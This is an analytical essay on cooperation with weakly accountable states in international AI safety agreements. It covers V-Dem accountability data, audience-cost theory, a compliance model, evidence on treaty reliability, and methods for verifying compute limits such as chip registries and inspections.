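# Cooperation with weakly accountable states in international AI safety agreements

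## What a weakly accountable state is, and what an AI safety agreement might ask of it

In an international AI safety agreement, governments accept duties meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The duties could be light, such as telling one another about accidents, or heavy, such as a limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build. No treaty yet sets such a limit. Proposals for one usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a system that counts as frontier this year may no longer count in two years.

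An AI safety agreement would have to include the few states whose companies can build frontier AI or come close to it, and the somewhat larger number with the money, land and electricity to host the computers it runs on. Several of these states have rulers whom no voter, judge or newspaper can remove or even seriously embarrass. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. The autocracies include China, home of the main rivals to the American developers, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have set out to host large data centres. An agreement would not cover the computers in such states unless they joined, and if they did, it would have to rest on something other than the domestic checks that make governments elsewhere explain themselves.

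### Accountability and its measurement

A government is accountable to someone if it has to tell them what it is doing, justify it, and face punishment if it behaves badly. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) builds on that idea and defines accountability as "de facto constraints on the government's use of political power", which work through demands for justification and possible penalties. "De facto" means that the constraints must work in practice. If a president ignores the supreme court's rulings, the court does not constrain the government, whatever powers the constitution grants it.

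They sort these constraints by source. Vertical accountability comes from citizens, through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as a legislature that questions ministers, a court that rules against them, or an ombudsman who opens an investigation. Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society, whose tools, according to a V-Dem policy brief, include publicity and protest. Journalists can expose a minister but cannot dismiss one, so diagonal accountability works only if voters, courts or legislators act on what the journalists find. Elections have the opposite limitation, since they let voters punish a government but produce little information about what went wrong. A promise about AI needs both kinds of check, because someone has to notice a breach and someone has to impose consequences for it.

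The data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to rate features of institutions that can't be measured by counting. For vertical accountability, the experts rate seven aspects of election quality, including voter intimidation and the independence of the electoral authority, and three aspects of how freely parties can form and oppose the government. The vertical index also includes the share of people who can vote and whether the chief executive is subject to election. For horizontal accountability, the experts rate whether the legislature questions and investigates the executive in practice, whether courts are independent and the government complies with them, whether other state bodies investigate officials, and whether the executive respects the constitution. Diagonal accountability has fourteen indicators,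 including the harassment of journalists and the repression of civil society groups.

One statistical model combines the experts' answers to each question. A second, Bayesian model then treats each of the three kinds of accountability as a hidden quantity reflected in the ratings, and overall accountability as a further hidden quantity underlying all three. Countries without elections have no election quality to rate, so the model treats them as having less vertical accountability than countries with elections. It handles countries without legislatures in the same way.

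All of this still rests on expert judgement, which is presumably hardest to make about the most secretive governments. The method distinguishes well between the three kinds of accountability, which can change at different times. Lührmann and colleagues show that in South Africa's transition from apartheid, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 with attempts at reform from above. Diagonal accountability began to rise only in 1990, when the government released political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. They add that states that are not democracies can also have courts, legislatures and other checks.

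A weakly accountable state is one in which these checks seldom constrain the rulers. There is no cutoff score that separates such states from others. Accountability varies widely even within the European Union. *Government accountability*, a 2024 country ranking that draws on V-Dem's overall index, ranks Denmark first among the 27 members with 1.99 points and Hungary last with 0.43, with an average of 1.45.

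V-Dem's yearly report ranks countries by a related measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index combines elections and the freedoms of speech, press and association with a "liberal component" that covers the rule of law, civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. This component is the report's closest equivalent to horizontal accountability. The figures below come from Nord and colleagues, who flag a change since 2015 only if it is substantial and statistically significant.

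| State | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Rank among 179 | Liberal component, 2025 | Index since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | 1 | 0.98 | No flagged change |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.75 | Flagged fall |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | 0.26 | No flagged change |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 167 | 0.18 | No flagged change |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.14 | No flagged change |

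The order of the last three means little because their margins of uncertainty overlap on the overall index, but the gap between them and Denmark is meaningful.

The American trend stands out. In the yearly series that Pew Research Center compiled from V-Dem, the United States scored 0.85 in 2015, 0.73 in 2020, 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem said in a statement accompanying the data that the 2025 drop was about three times the size of the next-largest in any country that year. The *Democracy Report* attributes it mostly to a decline in media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account, with some loss of judicial independence. The ratings of elections held steady, so vertical accountability stayed roughly the same while horizontal and diagonal accountability weakened.

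At 0.57, the United States is still far from the three autocracies in the table, and calling it weakly accountable would stretch the term. But an AI agreement might have to last for decades, and its members cannot assume that any party, democratic or not, will keep the institutions it had when it signed.

### Hostility, incapacity and indifference

People often distrust a government for several reasons at once, and weak accountability is easy to confuse with the others. A hostile government wants to harm or outdo the other parties. A government without administrative capacity cannot carry out what it has agreed to, even if it wants to. An indifferent government does not think the danger is real. Any of these problems can make an agreement fail, and a state can be weakly accountable without having any of them.

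The United Arab Emirates is a fair example. Its liberal democracy score is close to the bottom of the scale, but its administration is capable. In the World Bank's government effectiveness ranking, as reproduced in HistorySaid's *China* under the year 2025, the Emirates are 11th in the world, ahead of Australia and Sweden, and China is 53rd. This compilation is second-hand and its dating is uncertain, but an error of a year or two is unlikely to change the overall picture. The country hosts American troops, so it is not hostile to the leading AI power. It also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Signing committed the country to little, but it suggests that the Emirates are not indifferent to the risk.

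A state can also be accountable but lack the capacity to carry out an agreement. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 300,000 people, scores 0.62 on the Liberal Democracy Index, above the United States. Its voters and courts can hold the government to a promise, but the government would almost certainly need to borrow inspectors if it promised to inspect a data centre.

A government's indifference to AI risk can change much faster than its institutions. People who attended American-Chinese talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. By May 2026 the paper was reporting alarm in both Beijing and Washington over the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. V-Dem's index for China shows no comparable change. American interest changed too. Jake Sullivan, who is not a neutral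 source because he was President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that the incoming Trump team had not seemed particularly interested in AI diplomacy, and that this had changed only in the weeks before he spoke.

Sullivan also said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. That suspicion comes from rivalry, and a freer Chinese press would not obviously remove it.

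Weak accountability calls for different remedies than indifference, weak administration or hostility. Better evidence can reduce indifference, and money and training can strengthen a weak administration. Hostile states have signed arms-control treaties when both expected to gain. None of this helps outsiders learn of a breach that a ruler wants to hide, or gives anyone inside the country the power to punish him for it. For a weakly accountable state to be a reliable partner, most of the checking has to come from abroad or from the way the agreement works.

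### Why most proposals would limit compute

A developer makes a frontier model by running a training program on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. The computing power used for training and running models is usually called compute.

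Training needs data, methods and compute, and compute is the easiest of the three to regulate by treaty. Data and methods travel as files or in people's heads, and a government could break a promise not to use a certain method without leaving much trace. Chips are physical, and few companies can make the advanced ones. A training run needs a great many of them, in one place or closely linked, and the buildings that hold them draw as much power as a town. A treaty can also set a numerical limit on compute, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. A limit on "dangerous capability" would be closer to what people fear, but the parties would have to agree on how to test for it, and they could run the test only after somebody had built the system.

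Compute limits become less effective as methods improve, because a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. They can also be circumvented. Model weights fit on a portable drive, and a thief who takes them avoids the expense of training. A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique known as distillation. The Los Angeles Times reported on a White House memo that accused Chinese actors of distilling American systems on an industrial scale and approaching the originals' performance at a fraction of the cost, though the memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. A compute cap therefore works best when combined with some protection for the weights and control over who can query a model in bulk.

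Control over the ingredients is concentrated, mostly in accountable states. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States has the largest share of the big data centres and restricts which chips Chinese buyers may have. The Los Angeles Times listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American players in the race for human-level AI.

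China has strong AI developers, including DeepSeek, but they are short of chips and money. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the paper that the heads of China's top laboratories speak openly about their lack of compute, and that some doubt they will ever catch up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also pointed to a gap in finance. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies about $20 billion.

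China's weak accountability makes it harder for outsiders to judge its account of its AI strategy. Beijing says it aims to use AI across the economy rather than race for the most powerful system. Most of the insiders consulted for the paper accept this, based on the guidance that the state gives its companies. Sheehan described a lingering doubt in the American AI community that the talk of applications might be cover for a hidden programme. An American programme on that scale would have to escape the notice of congressional committees and many reporters, though it might still stay secret for a while. In China no independent newspaper or parliamentary inquiry could settle the matter, so foreigners have to infer the truth from speeches, budgets and chip purchases.

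The Gulf states matter to an agreement mainly as hosts of data centres. They want these centres and have capital and energy, but the chips come from American designers and are subject to American export rules.

A ceiling on compute would bind the United States first, because American companies are closest to any useful ceiling. Other governments would rely on American promises as much as the United States would rely on theirs, which is another reason it matters whether the American scores are rising or falling.

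### Four forms of reliance

What an agreement asks of a state determines how much the other members could lose if that state proves unreliable. These requests fall into four rough categories, ordered from those that require the least trust to those that require the most.

The lightest obligation is to report incidents. A government agrees to tell the other members when, for example, a model on its territory has escaped control or criminals have used one in a serious attack. An emergency line between Washington and Beijing, which officials were discussing in May 2026, would serve this purpose. If a state fails to report an incident, the others miss a warning they would not have had without the agreement either. The main danger is that members may come to take silence as good news and become less vigilant.

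More is at stake when a state promises to obey limits, for example to permit no training run above an agreed size. The other states will usually accept the same limit in return. If the state cheats in secret, the others have held back for nothing, and the cheat may gain a lead they cannot close. In some countries a leader who breaks a public promise suffers a political penalty at home, known as an audience cost, but that penalty may be small where rulers face few domestic checks.

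An agreement might also ask a state to host chips or inspectors. The chips may be in a foreign company's data centre that also holds a frontier model's weights. Although the company holds the contract and the passwords, the host government controls the police, the army and the power supply, so it can seize the hardware or press the staff to copy the weights. Hosting inspectors requires less trust in one respect than a bare promise to comply, because inspectors can check what the government says. But they depend on the government for visas, entry to buildings and their safety, and it can usually force them out if it wants to. Local employees who talk to inspectors also depend on the government for their safety.

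Giving a state a vote on the rules or a part in enforcing them requires the most trust. The state might sit on the body that sets the compute ceiling, judge whether another member has cheated, or help carry out the penalty. The other members then depend on more than the state's own good behaviour. It could block a finding against itself or an ally, pass confidential inspection reports to its own companies, or bring accusations against a rival for reasons unrelated to AI.

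The order is not strict. A country with one small data centre may be less worrying as a host than China would be as a party to a limit it could profitably break. A state can also take on one task without the next. A Gulf state, for example, could host chips under foreign supervision but have no say in setting the ceiling.

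## Why domestic accountability helps a state keep its promises, and when it does not

Governments have reasons to keep a treaty that have nothing to do with voters or courts. The treaty may still serve their interests. If a government cheats, the other members may stop cooperating, and if it breaks a security commitment, rivals may arm or form alliances against it. Autocrats face these pressures too. Domestic accountability adds the risk that voters or courts will punish the leader who breaks the promise, which may matter more to that leader than a loss spread across the whole country.

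### From broken promise to punished leader

The idea of an audience cost comes from work on military crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a political penalty at home that grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who did not intend to fight would not want to risk a growing penalty, so each side learns something about what the other really wants.

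Other scholars have applied the same reasoning to promises. Suppose a president signs a limit on AI training runs and then lets a national laboratory exceed it. The president will face consequences at home only if the commitment was public and a person or group in the country finds out about the breach and is able to impose a penalty.

Making a promise public is the easy part of domestic accountability, since autocrats sign treaties publicly as readily as other leaders do. An unpublished understanding between two governments has no domestic audience in either country, which is one argument for publishing a written text of even a modest AI agreement.

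Citizens can struggle to find out whether their government is keeping its promises, even in a democracy. Slantchev (2006) argues that citizens who hear only from the government and the opposition are unlikely to learn enough to threaten their leaders credibly, whatever the regime, because both sources have an interest in what citizens believe. An independent source, such as a free press, could help a great deal. On this argument, the recent fall in American media freedom matters more for treaty promises than the steady ratings of American elections would suggest. Openness also helps foreign governments. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitment*, compared the United States and Japan and argued that a great power's domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor its compliance with an agreement.

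In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged scholars' assumption that only democracies could manage the last step, penalizing the leader. She treats removing a leader as a coordination problem like the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, and each does better hunting rabbits if the others stay away. A minister can safely act against the ruler only if enough colleagues do so at the same time. In a democracy, free speech and independent courts let people safely find out how many others agree with them. Most citizens of an autocracy can't do that, but the people at the top sometimes can, depending largely on who controls the security services and senior appointments.

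Her main example is Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader whom his colleagues removed in 1964. They acted only once they had the support of the KGB and of majorities in the main party bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own and did not learn of the plot in time. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, so his fall did not threaten them. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, used Iraqi intelligence to find internal dissent and filled high offices with relatives and loyalists, who could expect to fall with him.

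Weeks adds that outsiders must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. If they cannot, the risk of punishment may still restrain the leader, but it will not reassure anyone abroad. Khrushchev's vulnerability was visible abroad, as British newspapers reported on his political troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis.

A leader in a weakly accountable state may therefore still face an audience that can punish a broken promise. The general public usually cannot find out about a breach and could do little if it did, but regime insiders hear things that newspapers cannot print and, in some regimes, can dismiss the leader. This argument applies less well to a secret training run, because Weeks was writing about public threats, where everyone around a leader can see a retreat. The insiders who know about a hidden data centre are likely to be the ones who approved its budget, and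 they have little reason to punish the leader for it unless it goes wrong.

The audience must also disapprove of the breach, and sometimes it does not. Democracies violate bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, about as often as other states do. One explanation is that voters can want laws that the treaties forbid, and a government facing a real election sides with the voters. A government could face the same pressure to break an AI limit if the public came to believe that the limit was depriving the country of jobs or a military advantage.

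Foreign governments can try to strengthen the domestic penalty for cheating by aiming their own penalties at the leader. McGillivray and Smith (2000) describe how other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated and resume once someone else takes office. Citizens who can easily replace the leader then have a reason to do so, and a leader who foresees this has a reason not to cheat. If nobody can remove the leader, the same policy stops cooperation for as long as that leader stays in power, perhaps for decades.

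### A simple model of compliance

A simple model helps compare how much domestic punishment, detection and the benefits of cooperation matter. Suppose a government makes a one-time gain *g* by cheating. The other members detect the breach with probability *q*. If they do, the leader suffers a penalty *a* at home, cooperation ends, and the state loses *c* in every later period. If nobody detects the breach, cooperation continues.

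Governments value future benefits less than present ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures by how much: with δ = 0.8, a benefit one period away is worth 80% of the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away is worth 64%. The whole stream of lost cooperation is therefore worth δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* and so on, which adds up to δ*c*/(1 − δ). The state complies if the gain from cheating is no larger than the expected loss:

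*g* ≤ *q* × [*a* + δ*c*/(1 − δ)]

If *c* = 1, δ = 0.8 and *g* = 3, the lost cooperation is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4. A leader who also faces a domestic penalty of 3 loses 7 if cheating is detected, so a detection probability above 3/7, or about 0.43, is enough to deter a gain of 3. Without the domestic penalty, the leader loses only 4, and the probability has to reach 3/4, or 0.75.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for an AI agreement, and different values would give different thresholds. The model can still show how the terms trade off against each other.

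| Situation | *a* | δ | *g* | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader faces a domestic penalty | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Leader faces no domestic penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| No penalty, but the ruler expects to stay for a long time | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| No penalty, and the ruler may fall soon | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | None is high enough |
| Voters reward the breach | −1 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.00 |
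| Leader faces a domestic penalty, but the prize is larger | 3 | 0.8 | 10 | None is high enough |

The rows with different discount factors make regimes harder to rank. An autocrat who expects to rule for twenty more years may care more about future cooperation than a president with eighteen months left, and in the table this patience outweighs the lack of a domestic penalty. An autocrat who fears a coup is a much worse risk, because cooperation after the coup is worth nothing to him.

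Compliance also depends on what the state has promised. Hiding an AI accident probably brings a small *g*, and at *g* = 1 even a leader who faces no domestic penalty complies once the chance of detection reaches 0.25. A limit on training runs is much harder to keep.

The members can change some of these quantities through the agreement. Leeds (2000), in *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation*, uses game theory to work out when an agreement can enforce itself and when extra provisions can help by changing the parties' incentives. For example, inspections raise *q* and shared benefits raise *c*.

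The model overstates the reliability of unaccountable governments because it gives every state the same chance of detection. A free press and an inquisitive legislature make discovery more likely as well as more damaging to the leader. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.6 in an open state and 0.4 in a closed one. A leader who is caught loses 4 in either state, plus another 3 at home in the open one. The expected loss is then 4.2 in the open state and 1.6 in the closed one, so only the open state would forgo a gain of 3 from breaking the agreement.

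The model fails altogether if *g* is a decisive AI lead, meaning an advantage so large that the other states can no longer resist whoever holds it. Raising *g* does not fix this, because the formula assumes that the other members can still withdraw their cooperation after they discover the breach, and that losing it would still hurt the state that cheated. A state with a decisive lead might not need their cooperation, or might be able to compel it. Its leader would also have little to fear from domestic opponents. Detection would then help only if it came early enough for the others to stop the project or catch up.

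### Evidence from military threats

Researchers have tested audience costs mostly on threats, because governments make threats in public and other governments visibly respond. Weeks used a data set of militarised disputes (threats and uses of force between states) from 1946 to 1999. For each dispute, she checked whether the target responded with military action. She assumed that targets resist less often when they believe the challenger will carry out its threat.

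Democracies appeared to have an advantage over autocracies as a single group, but the advantage disappeared when Weeks divided the autocracies by how they are run. She used logistic regression to estimate the chance that the target would resist, controlling for military strength, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. The chance was about 27% when the challenger was a democracy, a single-party state or a monarchy in which the extended family rules together. It was about 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes, where one person controls the security services and access to high office. The estimates were imprecise, and the intervals for most types of autocracy overlapped with the rate for democracies, but personalist regimes were clearly different.

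This evidence suggests that whether a state holds free elections matters less than whether anyone in it can remove the leader. That would be fairly good news for an AI agreement if China and Saudi Arabia still fitted the types of regime that performed well, but they may not. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping has removed several of the country's most senior generals, including some he had promoted himself. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained dozens of princes and businessmen in 2017, which suggests that the royal family no longer rules collectively. Neither country is a textbook personalist regime, but both have moved in that direction since the period that Weeks studied.

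Other researchers doubt that the threat data can support conclusions this strong. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the evidence that democratic threats work better and found that the usual data sets contain few successful democratic threats. In their own data set of demands backed by force, democracies did no better than other states. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, the kind most likely to end in war. Democratic leaders can therefore choose the crises in which they commit themselves publicly, and a test that ignores this will attribute the effects of easier disputes to democratic institutions.

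Audience costs are also hard to measure. Nobody observes them directly, so researchers have generally used regime type as a proxy. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes that this prevents researchers from directly testing whether the costs vary with regime type.

Clear historical cases of the public punishing a leader for breaking his word are also scarce. In crises since 1945, leaders have mostly avoided threats they could not back out of, and domestic audiences have tended to care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. If that carries over to treaties, American voters would punish a breach of an AI agreement more because they feared AI than because their president had broken his word. Voters who worried more about losing to China might well approve of the breach.

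### Evidence from treaties and alliances

An AI agreement is a promise to cooperate, so research on cooperation is more directly relevant than research on threats. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, uses a game-theoretic model in which leaders differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can survive a policy failure and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. The model implies that two democracies, or two autocracies, will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Leeds found a matching pattern in COPDAB, a data bank of events between states, compiled largely from newspapers, that ends in the 1970s.

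The most important pairing for frontier AI, the United States and China, is between a democracy and an autocracy. A plausible reading of the model is that the democratic leader fears suffering at home if the partner cheats, while the autocratic leader finds it hard to prove that he won't cheat. However, the pattern concerns how often states cooperate, and many of the mixed pairs that didn't get along date from the Cold War.

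Some autocracies cooperate more than others. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that single-party regimes have more of the features that help democracies cooperate, such as leaders who answer to others and policies that one person cannot change at will. In their analysis of recorded interactions between states, single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones. Cottiero and Haggard (2021) cite this work in their study of regional organisations run by authoritarian governments, such as ALBA, which Cuba and Venezuela founded in 2004. They also describe research suggesting that such organisations can make democratisation less likely, so outsiders may not always welcome cooperation between autocracies.

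Chyzh (2014) examined both whether states sign international agreements and whether they comply afterwards. Party-based autocracies under a dominant individual, a type she calls "bossism", were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

Chyzh also found that states of every type were more likely to sign an agreement, and less likely to comply with it, when the other party was a boss than when it was a democracy. Admitting an unreliable member may therefore make otherwise reliable members less likely to comply, presumably because they expect it to cheat and see little point in restraint. That would be a serious problem for an agreement to limit AI, where each state holds back only because the others do.

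The convention against torture is a well-known case of signing without complying. James Vreeland noticed that dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to join it than those that did not, and in 2008 he offered an explanation. In a dictatorship with no rival parties, few people dare to defy the government, so it tortures fewer people, and nobody is strong enough to demand a gesture such as joining the convention. A dictatorship that tolerates several parties faces more open opposition and uses more torture, but the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, including joining the convention.

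Vreeland argues that domestic pressure was strong enough to make governments sign a treaty against torture but too weak to stop the torture, which challenges the idea that some accountability is always better than none. A government could similarly join an AI agreement to satisfy a scientific establishment or a foreign partner, without intending to restrain its laboratories.

Military alliances provide a large body of evidence on whether states keep security promises, but the results conflict. Frequent changes of leader in democracies seem to damage alliances less than the rarer upheavals in autocracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001 and recorded when a new leader came to power with a different base of domestic support. Such a change made an alliance more likely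 to end early in nondemocracies, but not in democracies.

A later book, *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022), extended the argument to foreign policy more generally and again found democracies more consistent. In Rice University's announcement of the book, *New Rice book*, Leeds acknowledged that Brexit and some of President Trump's changes had led many people to doubt that finding. She thought they might be exceptions, but called the effect of polarisation and democratic backsliding an open question. The United States has since moved further in that direction, and its record of lawfully leaving treaties is relevant to any long-lived agreement.

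Elections do not explain every policy reversal by a democracy. *Paths towards coalition defection* examines why democracies pulled out of the Iraq War early and finds that a new leader led to withdrawal only when combined with left-wing partisanship and no upcoming elections. Often the leader who had sent the troops withdrew them without facing an election at the time.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the one about turnover. They found that democracies were less reliable at intervening when their allies went to war. They argue that reliability should not be judged by how long an alliance lasts, because states may sign formal alliances precisely when their informal promises would not be believed. Their explanation for the finding is that most voters pay little attention to foreign commitments,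 organised interests have a large influence on policy, and the next government may serve different interests.

The disagreement is partly about what reliability means. An alliance can last forty years without anyone having to fight for it. Similarly, an AI limit would be easy to keep while no member's companies were close to it, and the useful test would come when one of them wanted to exceed it. Gartzke and Gleditsch's measure, which concerns whether allies join a war, is closer to that test. But joining a war is a very public act, and it demands sacrifices that obeying a compute limit does not.

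Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, suggest that regime type may have little to do with whether a state keeps its promises. The conditions that help a state become democratic may also make those promises easier to keep. When they modelled state development alongside behaviour in alliances, democracies were no more reliable than other states. They also found that alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable.

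States that depend on promises from accountable governments seem to discount them. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* recounts that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60%. Poland prepared for the possibility that the pledge would fail, even though NATO is one of the most accountable alliances in history.

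### States choose what they sign

All these comparisons of compliance share a weakness, which is that governments choose which treaties to join. They tend to join agreements that require what they would have done anyway, so a high compliance rate may show only that the agreements required little change.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996, in reply to scholars who had concluded from generally good compliance that enforcement did not matter much. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves a state from what it would have done otherwise. Shallow agreements need little enforcement because states gain little by cheating. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need larger punishments. In the model above, a record of perfect compliance could come from either a large penalty and good detection or a *g* close to zero.

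AI agreements could easily produce misleading compliance records. If a treaty capped training runs at a size nobody would reach for five years, every member would comply until then. A state with no advanced chips would also comply for as long as it had none. The other members could learn little from either record about what would happen when the limit started to bind.

Democracies can also look more trustworthy than their institutions alone would make them, because they are selective about what they promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, studied the design of alliances between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies tend to make only promises they expect to keep. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult in a crisis instead of committing them to fight, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to act.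 If accountable leaders avoid promises that would be damaging to break, their good record reflects caution when signing as well as restraint afterwards.

A government that reads a treaty closely and refuses what it cannot deliver is easier for a treaty partner to plan around than one that signs everything. But this selectiveness makes the past compliance of democracies a poor guide to how they would behave under a strict limit on frontier AI, which would require more than most of them have been willing to promise.

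Selection can also run in the other direction, as with the torture convention, which some of the worst offenders joined. A researcher therefore cannot correct for selection by slightly lowering the estimate of every signatory's compliance. The researcher has to explain why each kind of state signed, so studies that examine signing and compliance together, as Chyzh's does, have an advantage over those that look only at members.

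### Secret breaches

Almost all of this literature concerns acts that outsiders could see, such as whether the targets of threats mobilised or stood down, whether allies fought or stayed at home, and whether governments ended their alliances. A successful secret breach does not appear in such data, so a researcher would count the state as compliant until someone exposed it. If closed governments are better at hiding breaches, which is likely, the data make them look more reliable than they are. The finding that many autocracies comply about as well as democracies is therefore weakest for hidden breaches, where an AI agreement would most need it to hold.

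Accountability to senior colleagues did not stop Soviet leaders from breaking the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty in the 1970s and secretly ran a very large programme to develop such weapons for years afterwards. Its leaders did answer to their senior colleagues, as Khrushchev's dismissal had shown, but those colleagues did not restrain the programme because the leadership as a whole was responsible for it.

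Accountable governments can keep large secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most members of the Congress that funded it did not know its purpose. The project took place in wartime and broke no treaty, but it still gives reason to doubt that elections and newspapers would quickly expose a hidden AI programme. The literature contains no estimate of how much more likely exposure is in an open country than a closed one, or how long it takes.

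If foreign inspectors or intelligence agencies find a breach by an open country, its legislators and reporters learn of it, and the leader may have to answer for it. A closed government can censor the report or call it a foreign fabrication, so most of the punishment has to come from abroad. In the worked example, the accountable leader loses 7 if the breach is detected, and the unaccountable one loses 4. The other members could make up the difference by using inspections and technical monitoring to raise the chance of detection from 0.43 to 0.75. Or they could leave that chance unchanged and make cooperation 75% more valuable to the state, so that it had more to lose.

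## How violations can be detected where the press, courts and whistleblowers are weak

In the compliance model, a leader who faces no penalty at home is deterred only if the chance of detection is at least 0.75. Where reporters, courts and employees do little to expose violations, the other members have to rely almost entirely on verification to reach that level. Verification means the checks by which one party confirms that another is keeping the rules.

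Verification methods differ in how much help they need from the host government. Some need it every week, others mainly when technicians first install the equipment, and spying needs none.

### What verification has to establish

One of the most detailed schemes comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on published work and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Organisations that own or use that much compute would have to declare it, and inspectors would then have four things to confirm:

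- The declared jobs ran as described.
- Those jobs obeyed the rules, for example because the finished model passed a required safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- No other large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, exist.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of the four is easiest to get past. If inspectors would notice a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the state will build the hidden data centre. The overall chance of detection is then about 0.3, and better monitoring of the declared sites will not raise it.

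A closed state has its biggest advantage over an open one in hiding sites, because evidence of them seldom reaches a reporter. In Virginia, planning applications, electricity contracts and neighbours' complaints would reveal a large data centre.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Satellite images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, register its owner and location, and later visit the data centre to check a random sample. Cameras and jointly monitored gates would show whether chips had entered or left between visits.

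By one estimate, the registry and the chip counts could be ready within a year, and the gates within two. The millions of AI chips already in use are a harder problem, because nobody has tracked them centrally.

For most weakly accountable states, the first half of this record would come from abroad. A Gulf government could not easily understate how many chips its data centres had received if the factory and the exporter reported every shipment, although smuggling would remain possible. China makes some of its own AI chips, so the record of those chips would have to start with inspectors in Chinese factories.

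On-site inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors cannot yet organise the most demanding kind of audit, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

Export controls could give inspectors practice before any treaty exists. The United States already wants to know where its restricted chips end up, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export checks as a trial for later agreements. The options include video inspections, walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the person holding the camera, and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. The cloud audits are new, but the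 other two methods are relatively established. A government that wants American chips has a reason to accept such checks, and the inspectors would learn how it behaves when a check is inconvenient.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. Scher and Thiergart think this is two to four years away. It would work without inspectors entering the country, but each chip would have to hold a secret key that even a capable state could not extract.

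### Checking what the chips do

A chip count does not show what the chips are used for. Three of the six "layers" that Baker and colleagues describe are technical ways to find out. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if it worked perfectly, could check all four points by itself.

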